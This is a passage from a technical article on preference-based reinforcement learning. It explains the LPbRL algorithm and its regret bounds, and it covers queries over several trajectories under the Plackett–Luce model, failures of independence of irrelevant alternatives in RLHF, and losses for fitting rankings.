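# Preference-based reinforcement learning with choices among several trajectories and without an underlying reward

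## The dueling trajectory setting and the algorithm to extend

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act. In the standard problem, the environment returns a numerical reward after every action, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces this reward with comparisons. The agent acts out two episodes, an evaluator (usually a person) says which was better, and the agent learns from a series of such answers.

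Learning from comparisons is useful because people who build robots or self-driving cars often cannot write down a reward that captures what they want. Small errors in the reward can lead to very different behaviour, including "reward hacking", in which undesirable actions earn a high reward. A comparison is easier to give but carries much less information. Comparing two episodes yields one bit and does not show which action made the difference.

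*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) gives an algorithm for this problem, LPbRL (Logistic Preference based Reinforcement Learning), and proves bounds on how much it loses while learning. The paper ends with a list of possible extensions, including queries about more than two episodes and preferences with no underlying reward. Each of these two extensions breaks some parts of the algorithm but not others, so the parts need explaining first.

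### Episodes, trajectories and the evaluator's answer

An episodic decision problem has a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of states, a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. An episode starts in a state drawn from a fixed distribution and lasts $H$ steps. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$.

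A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may depend on the whole episode so far. Because transitions are random, one policy can produce many trajectories, some good and some bad.

Learning proceeds in $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the learner picks two policies, $\pi_t^1$ and $\pi_t^2$, and runs each once. The evaluator sees the resulting trajectories, $\tau_t^1$ and $\tau_t^2$, and returns $o_t = 1$ if it prefers $\tau_t^1$ and $o_t = 0$ if it prefers $\tau_t^2$. After $T$ rounds, the learner has taken $2TH$ actions and received $T$ bits of feedback on them.

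To learn anything general from these bits, the learner needs an assumption about where they come from. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that every trajectory has a hidden score. The designer supplies a feature map $\phi$ that turns a trajectory into a list of $d$ numbers. For a delivery robot these might be the distance travelled, the number of sharp stops, and whether the parcel arrived before noon. The score is a weighted sum of the features,

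$$s(\tau) = \langle \phi(\tau), \mathbf{w}^* \rangle,$$

where the learner knows $\phi$ but not the weights $\mathbf{w}^*$, and never observes a score directly. The Bradley–Terry model then links scores to answers. The probability that the evaluator prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(s(\tau_1) - s(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If two trajectories have equal scores, the evaluator is equally likely to prefer either one. A trajectory that scores 1 higher than the other is preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 higher about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference in scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Scale does matter, because doubling all the weights describes an evaluator with the same tastes who makes fewer mistakes. The model also rules out circular tastes, so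 an evaluator who favours $\tau_1$ over $\tau_2$ and $\tau_2$ over $\tau_3$ must also favour $\tau_1$ over $\tau_3$.

The analysis assumes known bounds $\|\mathbf{w}^*\| \le W$ and $\|\phi(\tau)\| \le B$. It also uses a constant $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ over the scores these bounds allow, which measures how flat the curve $\sigma$ can get. Where the curve is flat, a large change in score barely changes the win probability, so the learner gets little information from answers there. The constant equals $2 + e^{BW} + e^{-BW}$, which is about 5 when $BW = 1$ and about 22,000 when $BW = 10$. If the features are sums over steps, $B$ can grow in proportion to $H$, and $\kappa$ can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Pacchiano and colleagues treat $\kappa$ as a constant when they discuss their rates, which is reasonable for short episodes or rescaled features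 but can otherwise hide a large factor.

### Why the best policy may need a memory

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the total reward is a sum of per-step rewards, and there is always an optimal Markov policy, provided the policy can also depend on the step number. A score for a whole trajectory may not be such a sum, and then the best policy may have to depend on earlier states and actions.

A two-step example shows this. The first state is a caller's language, French or English with equal probability. Both lead to the same second state, a menu, where the agent replies in French or English. The evaluator wants the reply to match the caller's language, so $\phi(\tau) = 1$ if it does and $0$ otherwise. A Markov policy chooses its reply from the menu state alone, so it matches with probability $1/2$ whatever it does, while a policy that also uses the first state can always match.

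No per-step rewards can reproduce this score. The two matching trajectories together contain exactly the same state-action pairs as the two mismatching ones, so any sum of per-step rewards would give both groups the same total, whereas the score gives the matching group a total of 2 and the mismatching group a total of 0.

Writing the whole history into the state always restores the Markov property, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are $5^{10} \cdot 2^9$, or 5 billion, histories at the last step alone. A deterministic history-dependent policy therefore requires specifying more than 5 billion binary choices, compared with 50 for a deterministic Markov policy that may also use the step number. Pacchiano and colleagues nonetheless use the set $\Pi$ of all history-dependent policies as their standard of comparison,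 and describe this as one of the main technical difficulties of the setting.

### Regret, and two ways to compare policies

The score of a policy is the mean score of its trajectories, $s(\pi) = \langle \phi(\pi), \mathbf{w}^* \rangle$, where $\phi(\pi)$ is the average of $\phi(\tau)$ over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. The best policy $\pi^*$ is the one with the highest mean score. Regret adds up how far the learner's policies fall short of it:

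$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2s(\pi^*) - s(\pi_t^1) - s(\pi_t^2)}{2}.$$

The regret $R_T$ counts both policies in a duel, so a bad policy adds to the regret even when the learner plays it only for comparison. If $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round goes to zero.

The evaluator compares trajectories, but the learner has to choose among policies, and there is more than one way to extend the comparison to policies. Pacchiano and colleagues put the policies' mean scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and define $P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) = \sigma(s(\pi_1) - s(\pi_2))$. The average win probability is the chance that the evaluator prefers a random trajectory of $\pi_1$ to a random trajectory of $\pi_2$, which is the mean of $\sigma(s(\tau_1) - s(\tau_2))$ over pairs of trajectories. The two quantities generally differ because $\sigma$ is nonlinear.

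The two definitions can even disagree about which policy is better. Suppose that a safe policy always scores 0, and that a risky policy scores 10 with probability 0.2 and $-1$ otherwise. The risky policy has a mean score of 1.2, so the definition through mean scores gives it a 77% chance of beating the safe one. In actual duels, it wins almost surely when it scores 10 and about 27% of the time when it scores $-1$, so it wins about 42% of duels overall. The evaluator would therefore vote against the risky policy in most duels despite its higher mean score, because a score of 10 raises the mean a lot but can win at most one duel.

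This does not harm the learning part of LPbRL, because the answers $o_t$ come from trajectories and the algorithm fits them as such. But it limits one of the paper's reassurances. Pacchiano and colleagues define a second regret using preference probabilities between policies, and show that for $B, W \le 1$ it equals the score regret up to constant factors. Because these probabilities are defined through mean scores, the result does not imply that the learned policy wins most of its duels. The probability defined through mean scores equals the actual probability of winning a duel when each policy always yields the same trajectory, and also when the link between score difference and probability is linear, as in the main precursor of this work.

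### From dueling bandits to trajectories

That line of work began with dueling bandits, in which the learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list and is told which one won, with no states or episodes. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the bandit problem as essentially the single-state case of theirs. When there are states, the learner controls only the policy, and the trajectory that the evaluator sees depends partly on chance.

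The algorithm keeps separate probability distributions over the unknown transition probabilities and per-step rewards. In each round it samples two pairs of transition probabilities and rewards, computes the optimal policy for each pair, runs both policies, and updates the distributions after learning which trajectory is preferred. Wide distributions produce varied samples, which lead to exploration, and the samples vary less as data accumulate. In simulations on three small control problems, the method clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based algorithm and was competitive with a method that used the true rewards.

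Novoseller and colleagues also proved what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The rate is of order $|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}| H T \log |\mathcal{A}|}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the score is a sum of per-step rewards and that the preference probability is linear in the score difference. The rate holds only asymptotically, once the estimated transitions have converged. In 2020, Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, presented what they call the first finite-time analysis. Pacchiano and colleagues then proved a finite-time regret bound for scores that need not be sums of per-step rewards.

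### LPbRL step by step

Suppose first that the learner knows the transition probabilities. It can then compute the mean features $\phi(\pi)$ of any policy without running it, and the weights $\mathbf{w}^*$ are the only unknown.

Each round begins with a fit. Write $\mathbf{x}_\ell = \phi(\tau_\ell^1) - \phi(\tau_\ell^2)$ for the feature difference in an earlier round $\ell$. The algorithm finds the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, with a penalty on large weights:

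$$\max_{\mathbf{w}} \; \sum_{\ell=1}^{t-1} \Big( o_\ell \log \sigma(\langle \mathbf{x}_\ell, \mathbf{w}\rangle) + (1-o_\ell)\log\big(1-\sigma(\langle \mathbf{x}_\ell, \mathbf{w}\rangle)\big)\Big) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\mathbf{w}\|^2.$$

This is logistic regression on feature differences, and it has a single solution when $\lambda > 0$. If that solution violates the known limit $W$, the algorithm replaces it with the weights within the limit whose predictions are closest to those of the original solution. The result is the estimate $\mathbf{w}_t^L$.

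Next comes a measure of how far off the estimate may be. The matrix

$$\mathbf{V}_t = \kappa\lambda \mathbf{I} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{t-1} \mathbf{x}_\ell \mathbf{x}_\ell^\top$$

records how much evidence the duels have produced in each direction of feature space. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, made up of all $\mathbf{w}$ with $\|\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_t^L\|_{\mathbf{V}_t} \le 2\kappa\beta_t(\delta)$, where $\|\mathbf{v}\|_{\mathbf{V}}$ stands for $\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{V}\mathbf{v}}$. The radius uses

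$$\beta_t(\delta) = \sqrt{\lambda}\,W + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta) + 2d\log\big(1 + tB/(\kappa\lambda d)\big)}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights lie in this set in every round. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that many duels have tested and wide in the others.

The algorithm then discards policies that can no longer be the best. It keeps $\pi_1$ in the candidate set $\Pi_t$ if, for every other policy $\pi$,

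$$\langle \phi(\pi_1) - \phi(\pi), \mathbf{w}_t^L \rangle + \gamma_t \, \|\phi(\pi_1) - \phi(\pi)\|_{\overline{\mathbf{V}}_t^{-1}} \ge 0.$$

The left-hand side is the estimated lead of $\pi_1$ plus an allowance for error. A policy drops out only when some rival beats it by more than the error could explain. The matrix $\overline{\mathbf{V}}_t$ resembles $\mathbf{V}_t$ but uses the mean features of the policies played in place of the features of the trajectories that came out. The evidence comes from trajectories while the regret concerns policies, so the proof has to show that the two matrices stay close. The price is an extra term in the multiplier, $\gamma_t = 2\kappa\beta_t(\delta) + \alpha_{d,T}(\delta)$ with $\alpha_{d,T}(\delta) = 20BW\sqrt{d\log(T(1+2T)/\delta)}$. (The lemma that keeps $\pi^*$ in the candidate set actually uses $4\kappa\beta_t$ in place of $2\kappa\beta_t$. Someone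 implementing the method should take the larger value, which changes only the constants in the bound.)

The algorithm plays the pair of candidate policies that differs most in uncertain directions, which is the pair that maximises $\|\phi(\pi^1) - \phi(\pi^2)\|_{\overline{\mathbf{V}}_t^{-1}}$. Suppose there are two features, and past duels have left $\overline{\mathbf{V}}_t$ diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Two policies that differ by one unit only in the first, well-tested feature are 0.1 apart under this norm, while two that differ by one unit only in the second are 1 apart, so the algorithm prefers the second pair. It then records the answer, updates both matrices and starts again.

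The candidate set limits the regret even though the algorithm only explores among the survivors. As long as $\pi^*$ is a candidate, its distance from either policy played is at most the distance between the two. The regret of the round is then at most $2\gamma_t$ times that distance. A round can therefore have high regret only if the pair was far apart in an uncertain direction, and playing the pair reduces the uncertainty there. The squared distances over all $T$ rounds sum to only about $2d\log T$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the policy class, since all the uncertainty is in $d$ weights.

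Pacchiano and colleagues give no procedure for computing the candidate set or the most distant pair among history-dependent policies, and they report no experiments. LPbRL shows how many rounds of feedback are enough in principle, but it is not yet practical to run on a problem of realistic size.

### When the transition probabilities are unknown

Without the transition probabilities, the learner can no longer compute $\phi(\pi)$. Instead, it counts how often it has taken each action in each state, $N_t(s,a)$, estimates the transitions from the observed frequencies, and computes mean features in the estimated model. This adds a second source of error for every policy, since the estimated model may mispredict the trajectories the policy produces.

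The algorithm accounts for this error with a bonus. Each state-action pair gets a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N_t(s,a)}$, and the bonus $\widehat{B}_t(\pi)$ of a policy is the expected sum of these terms along its trajectories in the estimated model. The algorithm loosens the test for staying in $\Pi_t$ by the bonuses of the two policies compared, and increases $\gamma_t$ to account for errors in past feature estimates. To choose the pair, it now maximises the distance between the policies, weighted by $\gamma_t$, plus twice the bonus of each. This favours policies that lead into rarely visited parts of the environment, even if their features are not unusual, so the learner learns both the weights and the transitions from the same duels.

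In the proof, Pacchiano and colleagues divide the failure probability by $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ to make the error bounds hold for all policies at once. This is the number of deterministic Markov policies that ignore the step number, but the class $\Pi$ is much larger. They announce a covering argument for history-dependent policies in their introduction, but the proofs in the appendix do not use one. The gap looks repairable because they also quote a version of the key lemma that holds for all policies simultaneously, though a repair might change how the bound depends on $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $H$.

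### What the bounds guarantee

For known transitions, Theorem 1 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ (for $\delta \le 1/e$ and $\lambda \ge B/\kappa$)

$$R_T \le \big(4\kappa\beta_T(\delta) + 2\alpha_{d,T}(\delta)\big)\sqrt{2Td\log\Big(1+\frac{TB}{\kappa d}\Big)}.$$

With $\lambda = B/\kappa$ and logarithmic factors omitted, this is of order $(\kappa + BW)\,d\sqrt{T} + W\sqrt{\kappa B d T}$. The numbers of states and actions do not appear, and $H$ enters only through $B$ and $\kappa$. The dependence on $d\sqrt{T}$ is close to the best possible, given the lower bounds for linear bandits, a simpler problem in which the learner observes noisy scores directly.

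The abstract, however, gives the same result as $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}(SHd\log(T/\delta)\sqrt{T})$, with two factors, $S$ and $H$, that the theorem lacks. The difference is probably notational. The appendix uses $S$ for the limit on the weights that the main text calls $W$, and $H$ may stand for $B$, in which case the abstract agrees with the $WB$ part of the bound. A reader who takes $S$ for the number of states will conclude that the regret grows with the size of the environment, which Pacchiano and colleagues explicitly deny for known transitions.

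For unknown transitions, Theorem 2 gives, with common factors collected and with probability at least $1-15\delta$,

$$R_T \le \tilde{\mathcal{O}}\Big(\kappa d\sqrt{T} + H^{3/2}\big(|\mathcal{S}| + \sqrt{H|\mathcal{S}|}\big)\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|dT}\Big).$$

The abstract's bound again differs from the theorem's, and notation does not explain the difference. Multiplied out, the abstract's bound is smaller, of order $d\sqrt{T} + (|\mathcal{S}|+H^2)\sqrt{dT} + \sqrt{HT|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{S}|}$ up to logarithms. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 20 features, the terms that come from not knowing the transitions are about 1,265 times $\sqrt{dT}$ in the theorem and about 114 times $\sqrt{dT}$ in the abstract. The appendix derives the theorem's version, so that is the one to cite. Both mismatches remain in the version published at AISTATS, a machine learning conference, by Pacchiano, Saha and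 Lee (2023), which the proceedings page lists under Saha, Pacchiano and Lee (2023).

The constants are also large. With 10 features, $B = W = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, regret is at most 2 per round, so total regret cannot exceed $2T$ whatever the learner does. Theorem 1 improves on this trivial limit only after roughly 100 million rounds, far more than any human evaluator will judge. The bounds are informative about how regret scales with $d$ and $T$, but almost useless for estimating how many comparisons a real project would need.

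### The two extensions and what they break

In their discussion, Pacchiano and colleagues propose "generalizing dueling trajectory preferences to subsets" and, separately, preference feedback without an underlying reward model. Novoseller and colleagues had also suggested relaxing the assumption of an underlying utility, but neither group works out how to make its proposed extensions.

Suppose that the evaluator sees $k$ trajectories at once. The score, its weights and the definition of the best policy stay the same, but the likelihood must change because the answer is now a choice from a set or a ranking, and $\sigma$ only models a choice between two trajectories. The usual replacement is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The confidence set also needs a new derivation, because $\mathbf{V}_t$ is built from one feature difference per round, while a query now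 involves $k(k-1)/2$ differences, all linked by a single answer. The rule of selecting the two policies that differ most has no unique extension to larger sets, and a good set has to be informative as a whole. Regret would have to average over $k$ policies, so the suboptimality of each additional policy would be included.

Dropping the score breaks more of LPbRL. The evaluator can still compare two trajectories and return one bit, but there are no weights to fit. Without weights there is no ellipsoid around them, so the test for membership in $\Pi_t$ and the distance that selects the next pair are both undefined. The objective is also lost, because LPbRL looks for the policy with the highest mean score. Preferences between policies can now be cyclic, so there may be no policy that beats all the others. Without mean scores, the natural way to extend comparisons from trajectories to policies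 is the average win probability. The treatment of unknown transitions largely carries over, because its basic error bound applies to the expected value of any bounded function of a trajectory, and the probability of beating a fixed opponent is such a function.

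## What to ask about a set of trajectories, and what each answer is worth

An evaluator shown $k$ trajectories can name only the best one, list the top $m$ in order, rank all $k$, or judge each of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs separately. The last option amounts to a series of duels that reuse the same trajectories. For $k=2$, all four options are equivalent. For $k=5$, there are 5 possible winners, 20 ordered top-two lists, 120 rankings, and 1,024 combinations of ten pairwise verdicts.

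A question with more possible answers can yield more information, but how much it yields depends on how the evaluator chooses. Most of the theory assumes that evaluators choose according to the Plackett–Luce model.

### The Plackett–Luce model

Give each trajectory a positive weight $\theta_i = e^{s(\tau_i)}$, where $s$ is its hidden score. (These weights belong to trajectories, unlike the feature weights $\mathbf{w}^*$.) The probability that the evaluator picks trajectory $i$ as the best of a set $S$ is its share of the total weight,

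$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\theta_i}{\sum_{j \in S} \theta_j}.$$

To rank the trajectories, the evaluator picks a winner in this way, removes it, and repeats with the rest. For a top-$m$ answer, the evaluator stops after $m$ picks. With two trajectories, the formula becomes $\sigma(s(\tau_1)-s(\tau_2))$, the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose trajectories A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, so the evaluator picks them as best with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. To rank them A, B, C, the evaluator must pick A first and then B over C, which has probability $4/7 \times 2/3 = 8/21$, or 38%. This is the most likely of the six rankings, but the evaluator gives a different one 62% of the time.

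Equivalently, the evaluator adds random noise to each score, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), and sorts the results. A ranking uses one noise draw per trajectory, so it can't contain a cycle. If the evaluator instead judges the three pairs separately, with fresh noise each time, the judgements form a cycle with probability 8/45, or about 18%. A single cyclic answer is therefore weak evidence against an underlying score.

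### Why a winner from a large set is worth little more than a duel

When the evaluator names only the winner, offering ten trajectories instead of two does not reduce the number of queries needed in the worst case, except by a constant factor. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) proves this for a learner that has a fixed list of $n$ options with unknown weights and shows $k$ of them in each query. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner must return an option whose chance of beating the best one is above $1/2 - \varepsilon$. Every algorithm needs on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ queries on some list of weights, whatever the value of $k$. The paper also gives algorithms that come within a logarithmic factor of this limit.

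The proof uses a list where one option is slightly better than the rest, and altered lists where a different option is best. The learner has to tell the original list from each altered one. A query on $k$ options tests up to $k$ alterations at once, but its answer gives only about $1/k$ as much evidence on each, so the two effects cancel. For example, in a set of ten nearly equal trajectories, a slightly better one still loses about 90% of the time, so one more loss gives almost no evidence about its quality.

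When the trajectories are equally good, the constants can be computed using Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. Learning the winner among $k$ trajectories gives $1 - 1/k$ units of information, summed over the scores in the set. A duel, where $k = 2$, gives 1/2, so one winner gives less information than two duels, however large the set.

### What rankings add

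Saha and Gopalan show that top-$m$ answers reduce the required number of queries by a factor of $m$, again up to logarithmic factors. A top-$m$ answer is a sequence of $m$ winners, each removed from the set before the next is picked, and each pick adds roughly as much information as a single winner.

The same pattern holds for other goals. Saha and Gopalan's *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) studies how to find a nearly correct ranking of all $n$ options. This takes on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\ln(n/\delta)$ queries when each answer names only the winner, and $m$ times fewer when each answer ranks the top $m$. Their *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) studies regret, which grows each round by the average shortfall of the options shown. The lowest achievable regret grows like $(n/m)\ln T$, and larger sets don't improve this rate if $m$ stays the same.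 The paper's algorithm needs only sets of $m+1$ options, plus single options once it has identified the best one with high confidence. On this theory, a designer whose evaluators will name only a first and second choice has little reason to show more than three trajectories.

The table shows the results of the Fisher calculation for five equally good trajectories, with the information from one duel counted as 1. The third column shows the information divided by the number of trajectories, again scaled so that a duel counts as 1. The last column shows how many pairwise comparisons an efficient evaluator may have to make mentally.

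| Answer | Information | Information per trajectory | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duel (two trajectories) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Winner of five | 1.6 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Top two of five | 3.1 | 1.24 | 6 |
| Full ranking of five | 5.4 | 2.17 | 7 |
| All ten pairs, judged independently | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Asking only for the winner of five trajectories uses them inefficiently. The answer is worth 1.6 duels, while the same five episodes could have supplied 2.5 duels. The figure for asking about all ten pairs separately is an upper limit, because it assumes that the evaluator judges each pair afresh. If the evaluator instead forms one fixed opinion of each trajectory, the ten verdicts only give a ranking, which is worth 5.4 duels.

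All of this concerns trajectories of similar quality. When one option is much better than the others, a single winner can be far more informative. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, scale the weights so that the best option has weight 1, and measure accuracy by the gap in weights. Their bound on the number of queries contains the factor $\Theta_{[k]}/k$, where $\Theta_{[k]}$ is the sum of the $k$ largest weights. For $k=10$, this factor is 0.99 if all the other options have weight 0.99, but only 0.11 if they have weight 0.01. In the second case, the best option wins almost every query that includes it, and each win is evidence that it is better than all nine others.

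Rankings help less in such easy cases. The lower bound on the number of queries with top-$m$ answers includes a term of order $(n/k)\ln(1/\delta)$, because every option has to appear in some queries before the learner can rule it out, and a longer ranking cannot reduce that term. In simulations with synthetic Plackett–Luce evaluators, doubling $m$ roughly halved the number of queries.

These results suggest changing the question as learning proceeds. Early, when policies differ widely, asking for the best of a large set may be enough to discard the bad ones. Later, when the remaining policies are close, a ranking or a set of duels is the better choice. The theorems cover a fixed list of unrelated options, but LPbRL uses new trajectories in every round and learns $d$ shared feature weights, so $n$ has no direct counterpart there.

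### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under Plackett–Luce, the odds of choosing A over B are $\theta_A/\theta_B$ in every set that contains both, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example, A is twice as likely to be chosen as B whether or not C is present.

The property greatly reduces what the learner has to estimate. There are 4,845 ways to choose four trajectories from twenty. If the choice probabilities could change freely from set to set, each set would have three unknown probabilities of its own, for a total of 14,535. Plackett–Luce has 19 unknowns, one weight per trajectory with the overall scale left free. Saha and Gopalan's algorithms depend on this. Among the queries won by either A or B, A's share estimates the same number whatever else was in the sets, so the learner can pool all of them to estimate how A fares against B. (Splitting answers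 into pairs in this way is known as rank-breaking.)

The property is also a strong assumption. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that Plackett–Luce is the only probabilistic choice model that satisfies it, so assuming that odds stay the same across sets means assuming that scores exist.

### How near-copies distort the answers

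Adding A′, a near-copy of A that also has weight 4, raises the total weight from 7 to 11. The model then predicts that A or A′ will win 8/11 of the time (73%), up from 4/7 (57%) for A alone. But an evaluator who sees the two as the same option would still choose one of them 4/7 of the time, picking between A and A′ at random.

Fitting Plackett–Luce to such answers gives A too low a weight. A, A′ and B are each chosen 2/7 of the time and C 1/7, so the fitted weights are 2, 2, 2 and 1, and A ranks no higher than B. If the query contains a third copy of A, each copy is chosen 4/21 of the time and B 6/21, so the fitted model ranks B above A.

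Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* that including two responses of the same kind in a query can reverse what a system learns from human feedback. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to tune language models on people's preferences. In their simplest case, 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another. A query has two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, so their shares of the choices are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The fitted reward is then higher for the unpopular kind by $\ln(4/3)$, and a policy that maximises it will produce what most people do not want. With one response of each kind, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the fitted reward is correctly higher for the popular kind.

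Their general result gives a threshold. Suppose that a fraction $\zeta$ of the responses in queries are of the popular kind. With enough data, the fitted reward favours the other kind if the share of people who like the popular one is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}, \qquad k \ge 3.$$

At $k=2$ the formula gives a threshold of 50%, which is ordinary majority rule. For $\zeta = 0.8$, the threshold rises to 66% at $k=4$, so even a 60% majority loses, and it approaches 80% as $k$ grows. The problem worsens as the learner gets better at producing the popular kind, because queries then contain more responses of that kind, which split its vote. A learner that draws its trajectories from an improving policy could have the same problem.

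Xu and colleagues also tested this on a trained reward model. They took answers to one factual question from GPT-3.5, which tended to be short, and from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. GPT-4, standing in for human annotators, chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases, but one trained on sets with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer did so in less than 50%. This happened because three similar answers that split 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% that goes to the single GPT-3.5 answer. Since the annotators were simulated, the experiment shows how fitting can fail but gives little evidence of how often people treat different answers as copies.

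*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment in which people chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. Three of the 80 participants were excluded for failing an attention check. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group saw two additional, similar paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. The Plackett–Luce formula, known in robotics as the Boltzmann model, predicted 23% for this group. The group had only 37 people, so the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. The result is therefore precise enough to reject 23%, but not to distinguish no effect of the extra paths from a moderate one.

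Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories are in the set. In the example, A and A′ each have one twin, so their weights fall from 4 to 2 and their combined share returns to 4/7. The designer must decide how close two trajectories have to be in feature space to count as similar. Dividing the weights this way also makes the odds between two trajectories depend on the rest of the set.

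Separate duels avoid the problem because no third trajectory is present. A full ranking can avoid it too, because it keeps information that a winner-only answer discards. If the evaluator ranks A and its copy A′ next to each other, A still comes before B in two thirds of rankings, as it did without the copy.

### Testing for the failure

A practitioner could test Plackett–Luce directly by repeating a pair inside different sets, asking about A and B alone, then about A, A′, B and C, and each time computing A's share of the answers that pick A or B. Plackett–Luce predicts 2/3 in both cases. An evaluator who treats A and A′ as one option gives 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

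Detecting a difference this large with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 133 relevant answers in each condition. The larger query must be asked about 233 times to get that many, because some answers will name A′ or C. If adding the copy only lowers A's share from 67% to 62%, each condition needs roughly 1,650 relevant answers. Seshadri and Ugander report that R. Duncan Luce, who formulated the axiom, made a similar calculation for sets of two and three items and also arrived at thousands of samples.

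A test for every possible violation is much harder. Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number of samples must grow at least like $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the sum of the sizes of all the sets tested. This bound grows exponentially with $n$ if the test covers every subset of $n$ items. For twenty trajectories, $\sqrt{D}$ is about 3,200 for all subsets but only about 60 for all pairs and triples. They do not supply a test that reaches these lower limits. They also report that the standard tests in economics, such as the Hausman–McFadden test, performed badly in simulations, often rejecting the property when it held and missing violations.

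It is therefore more practical to test a few sets that seem likely to distort choices. Sets with near-copies are the obvious ones to test, but psychologists and economists have documented other effects. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it falls between two extremes. In asymmetric dominance, they choose an option more often when the set includes a clearly worse version of it. For a delivery robot, the worse version might be the same route with an extra sharp stop. The designer cannot apply one correction to all similar trajectories, because an equally good copy draws choices away from the original, while an inferior copy can make people choose the original more often.

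### The evaluator's effort and reliability

In the query counts, a ranking of five is one answer, although it takes more work than a duel. According to the table, a full ranking gives about 0.8 duels' worth of information per mental comparison, and picking the winner of five gives only 0.4. Duels are the most efficient if most of the evaluator's effort goes into judging, but ranking is better if most of it goes into watching, because five viewings give as much information as about eleven viewings in separate duels. This advantage shrinks if the evaluator has to rewatch long trajectories to remember them.

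Plackett–Luce also assumes that the evaluator is as careful with the last places as with the first, and as careful with ten trajectories as with three. Someone who orders the top two attentively and the rest at random provides only the information of a top-two answer. Proofs and simulated evaluators support the $m$-fold saving, but Bobu and colleagues' participants chose only one path each. This evidence doesn't show how reliable human rankings remain as $k$ grows, so a designer should measure that on the intended task.

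The designer can check how consistent an evaluator's answers are by showing some sets twice, well apart and in a different order. The designer should then compare the agreement between the two answers with the agreement that the fitted model predicts, which can be far from perfect. For three trajectories with weights 4, 2 and 1, an evaluator who follows the model exactly repeats the same winner only 43% of the time and the same full ranking 25% of the time. If the lower places agree less than predicted, the designer should ask for a shorter top-$m$ answer. Order effects are easier to detect. When the display order is random, each of the $k$ positions should win $1/k$ of the time whatever the scores are, so a surplus of wins for the first trajectory shown suggests bias.

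## Fitting a score to rankings and choosing the set to show

The logistic regression in LPbRL works only with duels, so a learner that collects rankings needs another way to fit the feature weights $\mathbf{w}$. It also needs a rule for choosing which set to show next. Most of the theory covers a simpler case than trajectories, in which the learner picks the options directly (for example, candidate answers to a question) and knows each option's features before showing it.

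### Two ways to fit a ranking

Number the options in the order the evaluator ranked them, so that option 1 is the best, and write $\phi_j$ for the features of option $j$. The full-likelihood method minimises the negative logarithm of the ranking's Plackett–Luce probability,

$$\ell_{\text{full}}(\mathbf{w}) = -\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \log \frac{e^{\langle \phi_j, \mathbf{w}\rangle}}{\sum_{m=j}^{k} e^{\langle \phi_m, \mathbf{w}\rangle}}.$$

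Rank-breaking instead splits the ranking into its $k(k-1)/2$ pairs and fits each one as if it were a separate duel,

$$\ell_{\text{pairs}}(\mathbf{w}) = -\sum_{j<m} \log \sigma\big(\langle \phi_j - \phi_m, \mathbf{w}\rangle\big).$$

In both cases the learner sums the losses over all the rankings collected so far and looks for the weights that minimise the total. Both losses are convex, so standard optimisers can find the minimum. The two losses are identical when $k=2$.

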